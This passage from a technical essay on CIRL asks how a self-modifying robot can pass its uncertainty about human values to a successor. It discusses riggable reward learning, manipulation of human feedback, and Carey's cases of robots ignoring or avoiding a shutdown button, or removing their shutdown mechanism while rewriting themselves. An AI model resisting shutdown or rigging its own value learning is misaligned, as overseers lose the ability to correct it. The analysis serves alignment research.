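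### When the posterior is not worth keeping

A robot that evaluates the future correctly keeps its posterior because later evidence might improve its decisions. If it expects no more evidence, it loses nothing by building a successor that maximises the mean reward under its current beliefs. Hibbard makes a similar point about observation in general. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model can already predict what will happen, so it gains nothing from further observations.

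The robot will often be unsure whether more evidence is coming. In the office-supply game, keeping the ability to learn is worth 17.5 if the human gives a demonstration and nothing if she doesn't, so if she gives one with probability p, the ability is worth 17.5p on average. If storing and updating the posterior uses computing power worth 1 to her, the robot should keep the posterior only if p is above about 6 per cent.

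The value of keeping the posterior can also fall quickly. After seeing the expert make two staples, the robot knows only that θ is below one half, yet learning θ exactly would raise the expected value of its batch by just about 0.28, from 67.5 to 67.8. Keeping the posterior is then not worth giving up 1 unit of value for a single batch, though it would be for four or more batches made for the same person. A robot that expected to stop after one batch could therefore rationally discard its uncertainty, and then serve her badly if she unexpectedly asked for more.

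Theorem 16 doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that a modification doesn't itself use or save resources. Everitt and colleagues mention that some modifications could be useful, such as one that saves computing time and leaves behaviour almost the same. If the robot's computation burdens the human, her reward function should include that burden, and the robot should weigh it against the benefit of learning. But if the designers add a separate penalty for computation that is larger than the burden on her, the robot may drop its posterior too early.

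The robot may also freeze its belief because it doesn't trust its successor to learn properly. Suppose the successor has a probability q of reading the demonstration backwards and making 90 of the wrong item, which would be worth 22.5 on average. Learning is then worth 67.5 − 45q, which is less than the 50 from freezing if q is above about 39 per cent. In that case the robot should freeze, even though the demonstration would be perfectly informative. This is a version of Neth's point about agents that doubt their own updating.

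Designers will find it hard to make a self-modifying robot learn more than its own calculation of expected utility justifies. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that occasionally take random actions, because an agent that only maximises expected utility may explore too little and get stuck with a wrong model of the world. These actions usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

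## What must survive a modification

A robot that judges its future by the joint distribution of θ and the evidence has a reason to pass its uncertainty on to a successor. Neither the 2016 CIRL paper nor Everitt and colleagues define what it would mean for a posterior to survive a rewrite, but the parts of the CIRL game suggest a definition. Let P(θ | h) be the original robot's belief after history h. A successor that takes over at that point preserves the posterior if it meets three conditions:

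- It gives every θ the probability P(θ | h) and attaches the same reward function to it.
- After any further history h′, it would hold the belief P(θ | h, h′) that the original would have held.
- It chooses its actions to maximise expected reward under that belief.

Copying the probabilities satisfies only part of the first condition. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.5 that a person prefers tea to coffee. It then sees an action that a tea drinker takes with probability 0.8 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.2, so its belief in tea rises to 0.8. A successor might start with the same 0.5 but assume that people act at random, and comparing the two beliefs at the moment of the switch would not reveal the difference. The successor would treat the action as equally likely from either person and stay at 0.5. After three such actions, the original would be 98 per cent sure of tea,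 while the successor would still be at 0.5.

### The belief and the value space

Even if the probabilities are copied, the successor can easily count the same evidence twice. The kitchen robot's belief in tea rose from 0.4 to two-thirds when it saw the person fill the kettle. Suppose its successor inherits the two-thirds and that morning's log, and treats the log as new evidence. The kettle observation then triples the odds again, from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, and the successor's belief in tea becomes 0.86. The successor could safely start from the current belief, or from the old prior and the log, but it has to know whether the probability it inherited already includes the log.

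The probabilities also mean nothing without a record of what each θ stands for. In the office-supply game, θ is the weight on paperclips, and a robot that has seen an expert make two staples acts on a mean θ of 0.25. If its successor reads θ as the weight on staples, it will make 90 paperclips, worth an average of 22.5 to the human. The original would have made 90 staples, worth an average of 67.5.

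A successor with a smaller value space in effect assigns the missing hypotheses a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A larger value space is less dangerous, but adding hypotheses lowers the total probability left for the existing ones. If the kitchen robot adds hot chocolate at 0.1, it can scale tea and coffee down to 0.6 and 0.3, which keeps the odds between them at 2 to 1. The successor's belief is not strictly the same as the original's, but it keeps everything the original had learned about tea and coffee.

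### When the successor describes the world differently

A reward function is defined over states of the world, so it depends on how the robot divides the world into states. A successor with better science may divide it differently. De Blanc (2011, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*) calls an agent's model of its environment its "ontology". He says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its old goal may not be well defined. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a given temperature, and its designers specified that temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

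An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its sensory inputs, which do not change with its theories. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designers wanted, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. The CIRL robot couldn't use this solution because it does not observe its reward.

His own approach translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states, then gives the new state the average utility under that distribution. The translation should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled the states. The agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The reverse should work too, and the two models should predict similar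 observations. A program searches for the pair of translations that minimizes the mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as intuition suggests it should.

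A robot with a posterior has to translate the reward function for every θ in this way. It must also translate its human model, because the likelihood of a human action depends on the state. The corridor shows a limit of the method for human values. Suppose one hypothesis is that a person wants the robot on the old second square. Under the translation, standing on the new middle square earns about half the reward. But we can't infer from the structure of the two corridors whether she would be half satisfied, fully satisfied or annoyed. It would be safer for the successor to treat her reaction as a new uncertainty and watch what she does.

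New concepts can also split an old hypothesis. If the successor learns to distinguish black tea from herbal tea, it must divide the two-thirds probability it had given to tea between them. A badly written program might instead give each the full two-thirds and then rescale, which would leave black tea at 0.4, herbal tea at 0.4 and coffee at 0.2. The total for tea would then have risen to 0.8 only because the hypothesis was split.

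De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it covers only models with a finite number of states and fixed sensors and actions. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Armstrong, who wrote about motivated value selection, has since worked on a related problem called concept extrapolation. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes this as extending a concept sensibly to new situations, such as extending "mass" after learning special relativity. The episode also covers whether such an extension is unique. If it isn't, two successors could both translate the old reward functions reasonably and still disagree about what to do.

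### The scale of the rewards and the rule for acting

Suppose the robot gives tea a probability of 0.4 and coffee 0.6, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Serving tea is worth 0.4 on average and coffee 0.6, so the robot serves coffee. If a successor doubles the reward function for tea and changes nothing else, including the robot's belief, serving tea is worth 0.8 on average, so the successor serves tea. For this choice, the doubling has the same effect as changing the odds on tea from 2:3 to 4:3.

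Suppose the successor doubles the rewards it assigns to a tea drinker. If its human model is Boltzmann-rational, it could also halve the β it uses for a tea drinker, which would leave every likelihood unchanged. The successor would then learn exactly what the original would have learned from any evidence, but still serve the wrong drink. Watching the person would not help it restore the old scale.

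A programmer could make this mistake while tidying up the reward functions. Suppose a robot is choosing a cake for a guest and believes with probability 0.05 that she has a nut allergy. The nut cake is worth −100 if she does and 2 if she doesn't. A plain cake is worth 1 either way. The nut cake is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1 on average, so the robot serves the plain one. If the successor rescales each reward function to run from 0 for the worse cake to 1 for the better one, the nut cake averages 0.95 and the plain cake 0.05, so the successor serves the nut cake. The rescaling has removed the information that serving nuts to an allergic guest is far worse than serving plain cake to a guest who could have eaten the nut cake.

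A successor that kept the belief and the rewards but acted on the most probable hypothesis would put the same guest at risk, because it would ignore an unlikely allergy. A successor that prepared for the worst case would keep serving plain cake until it was certain she could eat nuts, whereas the original would switch once the probability of an allergy fell below about 1 per cent. The rule for acting also has to cover decisions about future learning, since a successor that judges later evidence by its present estimate has an incentive to freeze that estimate.

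### How the successor reads the human

The human model is probably the part designers would most like to improve, and they might judge a new one by how well it predicts what people do. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's actions better but infer their values worse.

The proof uses two equally likely values of θ, three possible actions and nine observations. People with the first θ took action 1 twice and action 2 once. People with the second θ took action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Models A and B assign the same probabilities to the actions of people with the first θ. For the second θ, model A gives action 2 a probability of 1/3 and action 3 a probability of 2/3, which matches the data. Model B swaps these figures. The data are four times as likely under model A, so A predicts actions better. But under A, action 2 is equally likely from either person, so it gives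 no evidence about θ. Under B, action 2 favours the second θ by 2 to 1, which matches the data, since two of the three people who took it had the second θ.

The other six observations identify θ under both models. For the three people who took action 2, model A gives the correct set of answers a probability of 1/8, or 0.125, and model B gives it 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. (The paper prints model B's figure with an extra factor of 2/3, apparently by mistake, because that factor would reverse the result.) The example is contrived, but a designer who upgrades a robot's model of humans should test the new model's inferences as well as its predictions.

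A change in the human model can also do harm because the person doesn't know about it. Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference between literal and pedagogic people with the example of a garden. The robot knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both take the pavement.

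Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.5 to the grass being allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. Now suppose a pedagogic robot replaces a literal one and inherits its belief. The person has never thought about teaching and takes the pavement by chance, but the successor becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If she later crosses the grass, the successor can't use Bayes' rule to update its belief, because it gave her action zero probability and would have to divide zero by zero.

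The opposite change, from a pedagogic robot to a literal one, also causes trouble. Suppose the grass is forbidden, and a person who has learned to teach a pedagogic robot takes the pavement, expecting this to show that the grass is forbidden. Her new literal robot still assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed. If a short cut is worth 3 when it is allowed and −1 when it isn't, the robot will walk on the grass, because its expected gain is 1/3.

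Either person could have avoided the mistake if she had known how the successor would interpret her actions. The game's reduction to a POMDP requires θ to be the only private information, but after a private rewrite the robot's belief is private too, because the human can no longer work it out. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the solutions to larger games, the human gets more value because she teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. As with the two conventions in the office-supply game, a successor that interprets her differently could lose that gain.

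Telling people about the change may not be enough. Milli and Dragan found that, even when experimenters asked participants to teach, the pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. In a simulated population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

### The channel for human evidence

The robot learns only from the observations it receives. A successor might run on a different machine, use a worse camera, or receive a summary of the day instead of watching the person. It could then learn the wrong thing even if its belief and its model of the human were both correct.

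In the earlier example, the action had likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2. If the new camera confuses it with the alternative one time in ten, a successor that knows this should use likelihoods of 0.74 and 0.26, so its belief rises from 0.5 to 0.74. It learns less than the original would have, but its update is sound. A successor that doesn't know about the fault updates to 0.8. If the camera is stuck and reports the action every time, three reports are enough to make a successor that doesn't know this 98 per cent sure of tea, whatever the person is doing. A successor that knew the camera was stuck would stay at 0.5.

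A successor can strictly preserve the posterior only if its new channel carries the same information as the old one. If some loss is unavoidable, the successor at least needs an accurate model of that loss.

### A rewrite is not evidence about the human

A robot learns nothing about a person's values by editing its own code. If the person asked for the edit, the request may be evidence, but the robot can take it into account before making the change. The robot can therefore test any proposed modification by predicting the evidence that will arrive, working out what its successor would believe after each piece, and averaging those beliefs. The average should equal the robot's present belief.

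With a belief of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the original expects to see the action half the time. Its belief would rise to 0.8 if it saw the action and fall to 0.2 if it didn't, which averages 0.5. If a successor thinks the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.4, its belief would go to 0.67 or 0.25. Using the original's expectation that the action happens half the time, that averages about 0.46, so the rewrite has shifted the robot's expected belief towards coffee before the person has done anything.

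Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied this kind of tilt in agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. They do not discuss self-modification, but their definitions carry over to it. In their framework, a learning process is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

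Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π the agent might follow, from any point in the history. Otherwise it is *riggable*. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns about its reward function only by learning about its environment μ, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse doesn't hold, as their main example shows. A child is deciding between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, asks one parent, and adopts whatever that parent says. The type of process depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

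| Possible answers | Learning process |
|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, with equal probability | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations, with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If all four combinations are equally likely, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot change the expected result. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, and no fact about the world makes one answer correct. In the last row, the child is choosing a reward function.

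A riggable process can make an agent sacrifice reward. Suppose banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. In the last row, the child still asks the mother and gets 9, because asking the father would lead to a reward of 1, even though asking her is the worse action under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled, possibly with changes to their scales, so that an optimal agent would make such a sacrifice. A flaw in the learning process may therefore stay hidden until a successor changes the rewards.

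Another experiment trained agents in a small grid. The agent could pick up money, worth 10 points if banking was the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if medicine was. Each turn usually subtracted 0.1 points, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the agent already knew that she would say "banker", it still made a detour to ask her, which reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking and took the money. This was worth 4.9 points under its own uncertain estimate of the reward, but its true score was −0.1. It could have scored 0.9 by taking the stethoscope.

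With all four combinations equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 but earned 2.45 on average, while an agent that always asked the mother earned 5.0. A self-modifying robot could make the same mistake by choosing a successor that learns from whoever is easiest to consult.

The averaging test would not detect this last failure, because the process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues give a starker example. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is then rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it will be rewarded for losing. The probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier.

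In the kitchen example, a successor that swaps the labels "tea" and "coffee" passes the test if the belief is 0.5, and so does a successor that never learns anything. The test can therefore rule out a modification but can't show that it is safe. To be safe, a modification must keep the successor's belief the same as the original's after every possible history, as the definition requires, not only on average.

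A CIRL robot that updates with a correct prior and human model has an uninfluenceable learning process, because θ is drawn before the first action. This follows from the definitions. The guarantee fails if the robot counts whatever its successor believes as learning, because it can then influence what it learns by choosing the successor, just as it could by choosing which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general repair. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering. For self-modification, the corresponding standard would be the belief that the unmodified robot would have reached from the same evidence. However, they note that a learning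 process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a lot has to be right in advance.

### Does CIRL invite manipulation?

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) argued that CIRL robots would manipulate their own learning. CIRL specifies little about the human except that she knows the reward function. A robot that models her as perfectly rational, and can also predict and manipulate her, could force her to confirm, by word or action, that some easily maximised reward function is the right one. In his view, adding models with terms for bias and limited rationality wouldn't help, because the robot would steer the choice between models in the same way.

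A commenter who posts as jessicata replied that CIRL treats the true utility function as a historical fact, and gave an example. A robot thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin. Receiving it is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The robot expects her to report her preference truthfully 80 per cent of the time, whether or not she receives heroin. Giving her heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the robot would learn just as much from her answer without giving her any, so it doesn't.

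jessicata then described a design that would manipulate her. It uses one model to predict what people will do and a separate model to infer what they want. Suppose the predictive model correctly expects anyone who has received heroin to say she likes it, while the other model still treats the answer as 80 per cent reliable. After a "yes", the robot's belief that she likes heroin would be 0.32/0.44, or 73 per cent, so it values the plan at about 2.3 and gives her the drug. According to jessicata, nobody had proposed this as a good way to learn human values.

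Armstrong denied that he meant this. His robot assumes that people always choose optimally, and it knows that people who are forced to take heroin will take more. It can reconcile the two by concluding that people like heroin when someone forces it on them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that manipulation can't arise if human values come before the robot's actions in its causal model, because the robot's expected belief about those values is then the same whatever it does. He thought this would hold even if the model was bad, since a robot that doesn't realise it affects what people say has no reason to try to influence them. He wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

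Christiano and jessicata are right about the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, since θ is fixed and a single model covers both prediction and inference. But Armstrong's last example ends with a person receiving heroin against her will. The robot has drawn a false conclusion from a bad human model rather than rigged anything, but the result for her is the same. Christiano accepted in the same exchange that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult, and he doubted it would be possible. Armstrong said he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian proposal.

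Self-modification makes the two-model design more important than it was in 2016. A robot could start with a single model, then improve only its forecasts of human behaviour and keep its old rule for inferring values. In the heroin example, that upgrade alone raises the value of giving her the drug from −1 to about 2.3, even though the belief of 40 per cent and the human model used for inference both survive. The successor must also keep its predictions consistent with its inferences, or it will value evidence that it can manufacture.

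### Changes that do no harm

Many modifications meet the definition. A successor can calculate with odds instead of probabilities, look up likelihoods in a table or run on a faster processor, as long as it reaches the same beliefs and picks the same actions. It can rename every θ if it makes the same change in the belief, the reward functions and the human model. It can multiply all the reward functions by the same positive number if it divides β by that number.

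A modification can even add potential shaping to the reward functions, with a different potential for each θ, because shaping changes neither the robot's choices nor the likelihoods. A fixed bonus per step is harmless only if every plan lasts equally long. If the reward function for the coffee hypothesis included such a bonus, a robot that could finish early would have a reason to delay.

A robot can safely merge two hypotheses by adding their probabilities if the hypotheses will always give the same rewards and predict the same behaviour. The robot with the random coffee machine could have merged its two hypotheses about how strong the person likes her coffee, but it would have needed to tell them apart when the machine with a strength setting arrived.

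Speed is harmless in the CIRL game because the human and the robot act at the same rate. In a real kitchen, a faster successor might pour the coffee before the person has reached for the tea bags. It would have the same belief and rules as the old robot but would act on less evidence unless its designers made it wait.

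## When the preserved posterior is wrong

The definition of preservation compares a successor with the original robot, never with the person. If the original was wrong about her, a faithful successor will be wrong in the same way and keep misreading the evidence as the original did.

Suppose the person in the kitchen wants hot chocolate, but the robot's value space contains only tea and coffee. Under Bayes' rule, hot chocolate keeps a probability of zero whatever the robot sees. Even if she says "I'd like hot chocolate", the robot can only work out whether a tea drinker or a coffee drinker would be more likely to say that.

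### Growing confident in a wrong answer

Some mornings she makes the chocolate with water from the kettle, and on others with milk from a pan. The robot still expects a tea drinker to fill the kettle nine mornings in ten and a coffee drinker three in ten, and it starts with a probability of 0.4 for tea. After 30 mornings, its belief depends on how often she used the kettle:

| Kettle mornings out of 30 | Belief in tea | Belief in coffee |
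|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 19 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 21 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

Replacing one pan morning with a kettle morning multiplies the odds on tea by 21, so three replacements take the robot from almost sure of coffee to almost sure of tea. Both conclusions are wrong, but a designer who looked only at the probabilities would think the robot had learned a lot.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a particular set of hypotheses even if the model is wrong. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that it concentrates near the hypotheses allowed by the prior that are closest to the truth in KL divergence. If the person uses the kettle on 70 per cent of mornings, this divergence is 0.15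 for tea and 0.34 for coffee, so the robot will eventually become certain of tea.

The set can contain more than one hypothesis. If she used the kettle on about 64 per cent of mornings, the tea and coffee hypotheses would predict her behaviour equally badly, and the robot's belief would swing between them forever. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) then gave conditions under which it converges to a single answer, without assuming that the model is right.

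A robot that acts on its belief can also change the data it learns from. Once it starts serving tea, the person may stop filling the kettle. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners that act while updating a possibly wrong model, and notes that their behaviour sometimes never converges.

The correct hypothesis may be missing because the agent removed it, rather than because the designers left it out. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that simplifies its own hypothesis space to score well on a narrow measure. The agent may drop distinctions that look redundant for the score but that it needs to represent ideas such as consent or deception. It then treats people's corrections about those ideas as noise. If every later successor preserves the posterior faithfully,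 the loss from a single careless edit becomes permanent.

### A sign error in the reward function

A robot can have the right hypotheses but attach the wrong rewards to them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a robot that may have a programming error of this kind. At each step the human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow her advice. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2, slightly more than the safe one, or −50. The robot has the correct reward function with probability 0.9. Otherwise, a sign error makes it calculate the risky action's reward as 2 + 52θ, and it doesn't know that such an error is possible.

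The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it takes that action whatever it believes about θ. The human's advice makes no difference, because the robot expects her to recommend the risky action under either θ and treats a recommendation of the safe one as a mistake. One time in twenty the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

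Carey then lets the human tell the robot to shut down, which is worth 0 to her, after it has set out on the risky action. Whether this helps depends on how the designers build the shutdown:

| Design | Faulty robot when θ is 1 | Can the human get a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | No |
| Code forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the button | Avoids the button | No |
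| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No, 0 |
| As above, but shutting down pays what it expected from carrying on, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same payment, but avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids the button | No |

The last two designs use a version of utility indifference, a proposal to compensate a robot for shutting down so that it has no reason to resist. Carey thinks a small gain from avoiding the button is just as realistic as a small loss, because the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. He also points out that the detour could represent the robot removing the part of itself that carries out a shutdown, so this version of indifference would not make a self-modifying robot pass the shutdown mechanism on to its successor.

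The off-switch game's theorems do not cover these cases because they assume the robot's posterior is correct. Gleave, introducing *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, replied that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. He added that, as far as he knew, CIRL's inventors never believed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. That seems right, but designers want a shutdown button specifically in case they have implemented something wrongly.

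Carey's remedy is a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Ideally, designers can verify its code. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the robot's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but he doesn't construct one. Under his proposal, only the module and the robot's incentives towards it would have to be correct, rather than an entire posterior. The incentives look harder to get right than the module, since his own examples show how a tiny gain can upset them.

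### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they make mistakes. A robot therefore cannot avoid misspecification by learning both at once from behaviour alone. This ambiguity arises because the robot doesn't know which human model is correct. It can be far more damaging than the ambiguities described earlier, such as potential shaping, which remain even when the robot has a correct model.

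Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all of her skill, biases and errors. They assume the robot already knows her policy π exactly, so observing her further can't teach it anything. Any pair with p(R) = π explains her behavior. Such a pair exists for every reward function, because a planner can simply ignore R and always return π.

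If a person makes coffee every morning, for example, all of these explanations fit:

- She likes coffee and is good at getting what she wants.
- She dislikes coffee and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing and makes coffee anyway.
- She wants only to perform whatever action she performs at each moment.

Suppose the robot gives the first explanation a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01. Those probabilities will be the same after a thousand mornings. If it instead starts with 0.5 for each, and coffee is worth 1 to her under one explanation and −1 under the other, the expected value of coffee stays at zero and the robot never has a reason to make her any.

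When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes little more than two minus signs, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The last two are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can take any explanation that fits, work out the policy, discard the rest, and build either of them from the policy. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language in which such operations are short.

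They also argue that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the reversed explanation is troubling even without it, because a robot that accepted it would aim for whatever the person least wants.

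Economists face a similar problem when they use choices to judge welfare. In an example from *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), the same data fit two different populations. In the first, everyone is rational, but half the people give up one good for another at a high rate and half at a low rate. In the second, everyone has moderate preferences, but half the people are irrational. A policy that suits one population may not suit the other.

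Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A robot needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that an observer can deduce a person's preferences from her behaviour if the observer also knows how rational she is.

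Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to keep such assumptions modest in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A robot that assumed she made only random mistakes couldn't tell whether she had underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or had overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the second explanation, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. If the robot has that knowledge, it first learns how she plans from those tasks, then uses this to infer what she wants in the others.

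In the simulated experiments, learning the planner sometimes led to more accurate reward inference than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that represented the planner was inaccurate, and this reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. The assumptions seem to remove the obstacle in principle, but a hard engineering problem remains.

Designers might not need a perfect human model, though. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the model can, in the worst case, badly mislead a robot that infers the single most likely θ. For any demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, yet the robot's squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes her behaviour at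 precisely the actions in the data, which ordinary human biases are unlikely to do.

Their more hopeful result is a bound:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of an action curves as θ changes. If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.01, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.1, and halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The bound requires the likelihood to have a single smooth peak in θ. Hong and colleagues show that this condition fails in a simple navigation problem, but in their experiments, including one with real human demonstrations, small model errors did not cause large reward errors. The result gives designers a good reason to improve an approximately correct human model, but it doesn't provide a way to get one, because Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed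 planner also predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

### More than one utility function

All these methods assume that the person has a single reward function. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that a CIRL robot can be uncertain about which utility function she has, but not about whether she has one. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, there is no true θ, and the posterior concentrates on whichever wrong θ best predicts her behavior.

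Spizzirri combines this with two other arguments. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, and an AI system changes the world in which its designers defined its values. He imagines an assistant that must get users' consent, which its designers define as explicit approval. Users grow to trust the assistant and start approving things they would otherwise refuse. If every θ in its value space counts approval as consent, the assistant can't represent the possibility that it has manipulated its users.

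He proposes an "open specification", in which the system keeps revising its values and the concepts behind them through contact with people. Retraining more often would not be enough, because the system would still pursue a fixed target between updates. By this standard, strictly preserving the posterior is part of the problem, since it carries the same concepts into every successor.

A defender of CIRL can reply that even a person with incommensurable values has to choose, and so does a robot. Spizzirri accepts this but wants the choice to depend on context and stay open to revision. A reward function can already depend on context, and θ could describe how the person would revise her views after reflection, so some of what he asks for would fit into a larger value space. He also admits that open systems might drift away from human values or respond to manipulation, and that checking them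 would be at least as hard as checking closed ones. So far he has offered requirements for such a system rather than an algorithm. Still, the consent example is a serious problem for CIRL, because designers can't add a distinction that nobody has thought of yet.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes a narrower criticism and proposes a mathematical remedy. It proves that if the robot forces a person to choose between incomparable options, she will look irrational to it, because she may choose differently each time.

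Suppose the human is comparing a quiet flat with a central one and can't say which is better. When forced to choose, she picks each half the time, so a robot that assumes she has one utility function concludes that the flats are equally good. Then the landlord of the quiet flat adds a balcony. She always prefers the quiet flat with the balcony to the same flat without it, but she still can't compare it with the central flat, so she still picks each half the time. If the balcony is worth 1 and β is 5, the robot expects her to choose the improved flat over the central one 99 per cent of the time. No single utility function fits all her choices, however many flats she sees. The robot may also mistake her changes of mind for errors, which gives it less reason to defer to her, as in the off-switch game.

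Benavoli and colleagues would let her answer "both" and have the robot learn several utility functions at once. In one demonstration, the robot learned two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices, up to changes of scale that don't affect what she chooses. Their approach extends CIRL more than it rejects it, since the robot still starts uncertain, learns from her behaviour and holds a posterior. In 1,000 simulations of their assistance game, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. But the robot can no longer make every choice by acting on a mean reward, so it also needs a rule for options that neither utility function can rank, and its successors would have to inherit that rule.

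For shutdown, they propose giving the human's instructions absolute priority over the robot's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could make up for disobeying. A sign error in the task reward then couldn't override an instruction. But if the priority covered only instructions already given, Carey's robot could still avoid the button, so the priority would also have to rule out avoiding it.

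### Leaving room for correction

The simplest remedy for a missing hypothesis is a wider value space. If the kitchen robot had given hot chocolate a prior of 1 per cent, and expected a hot chocolate drinker to use the kettle on 70 per cent of mornings, the probability it assigned to hot chocolate would have risen to 72 per cent after it saw the kettle used on 21 mornings out of 30. But a wider space takes more computation, and designers can include only the hypotheses they think of.

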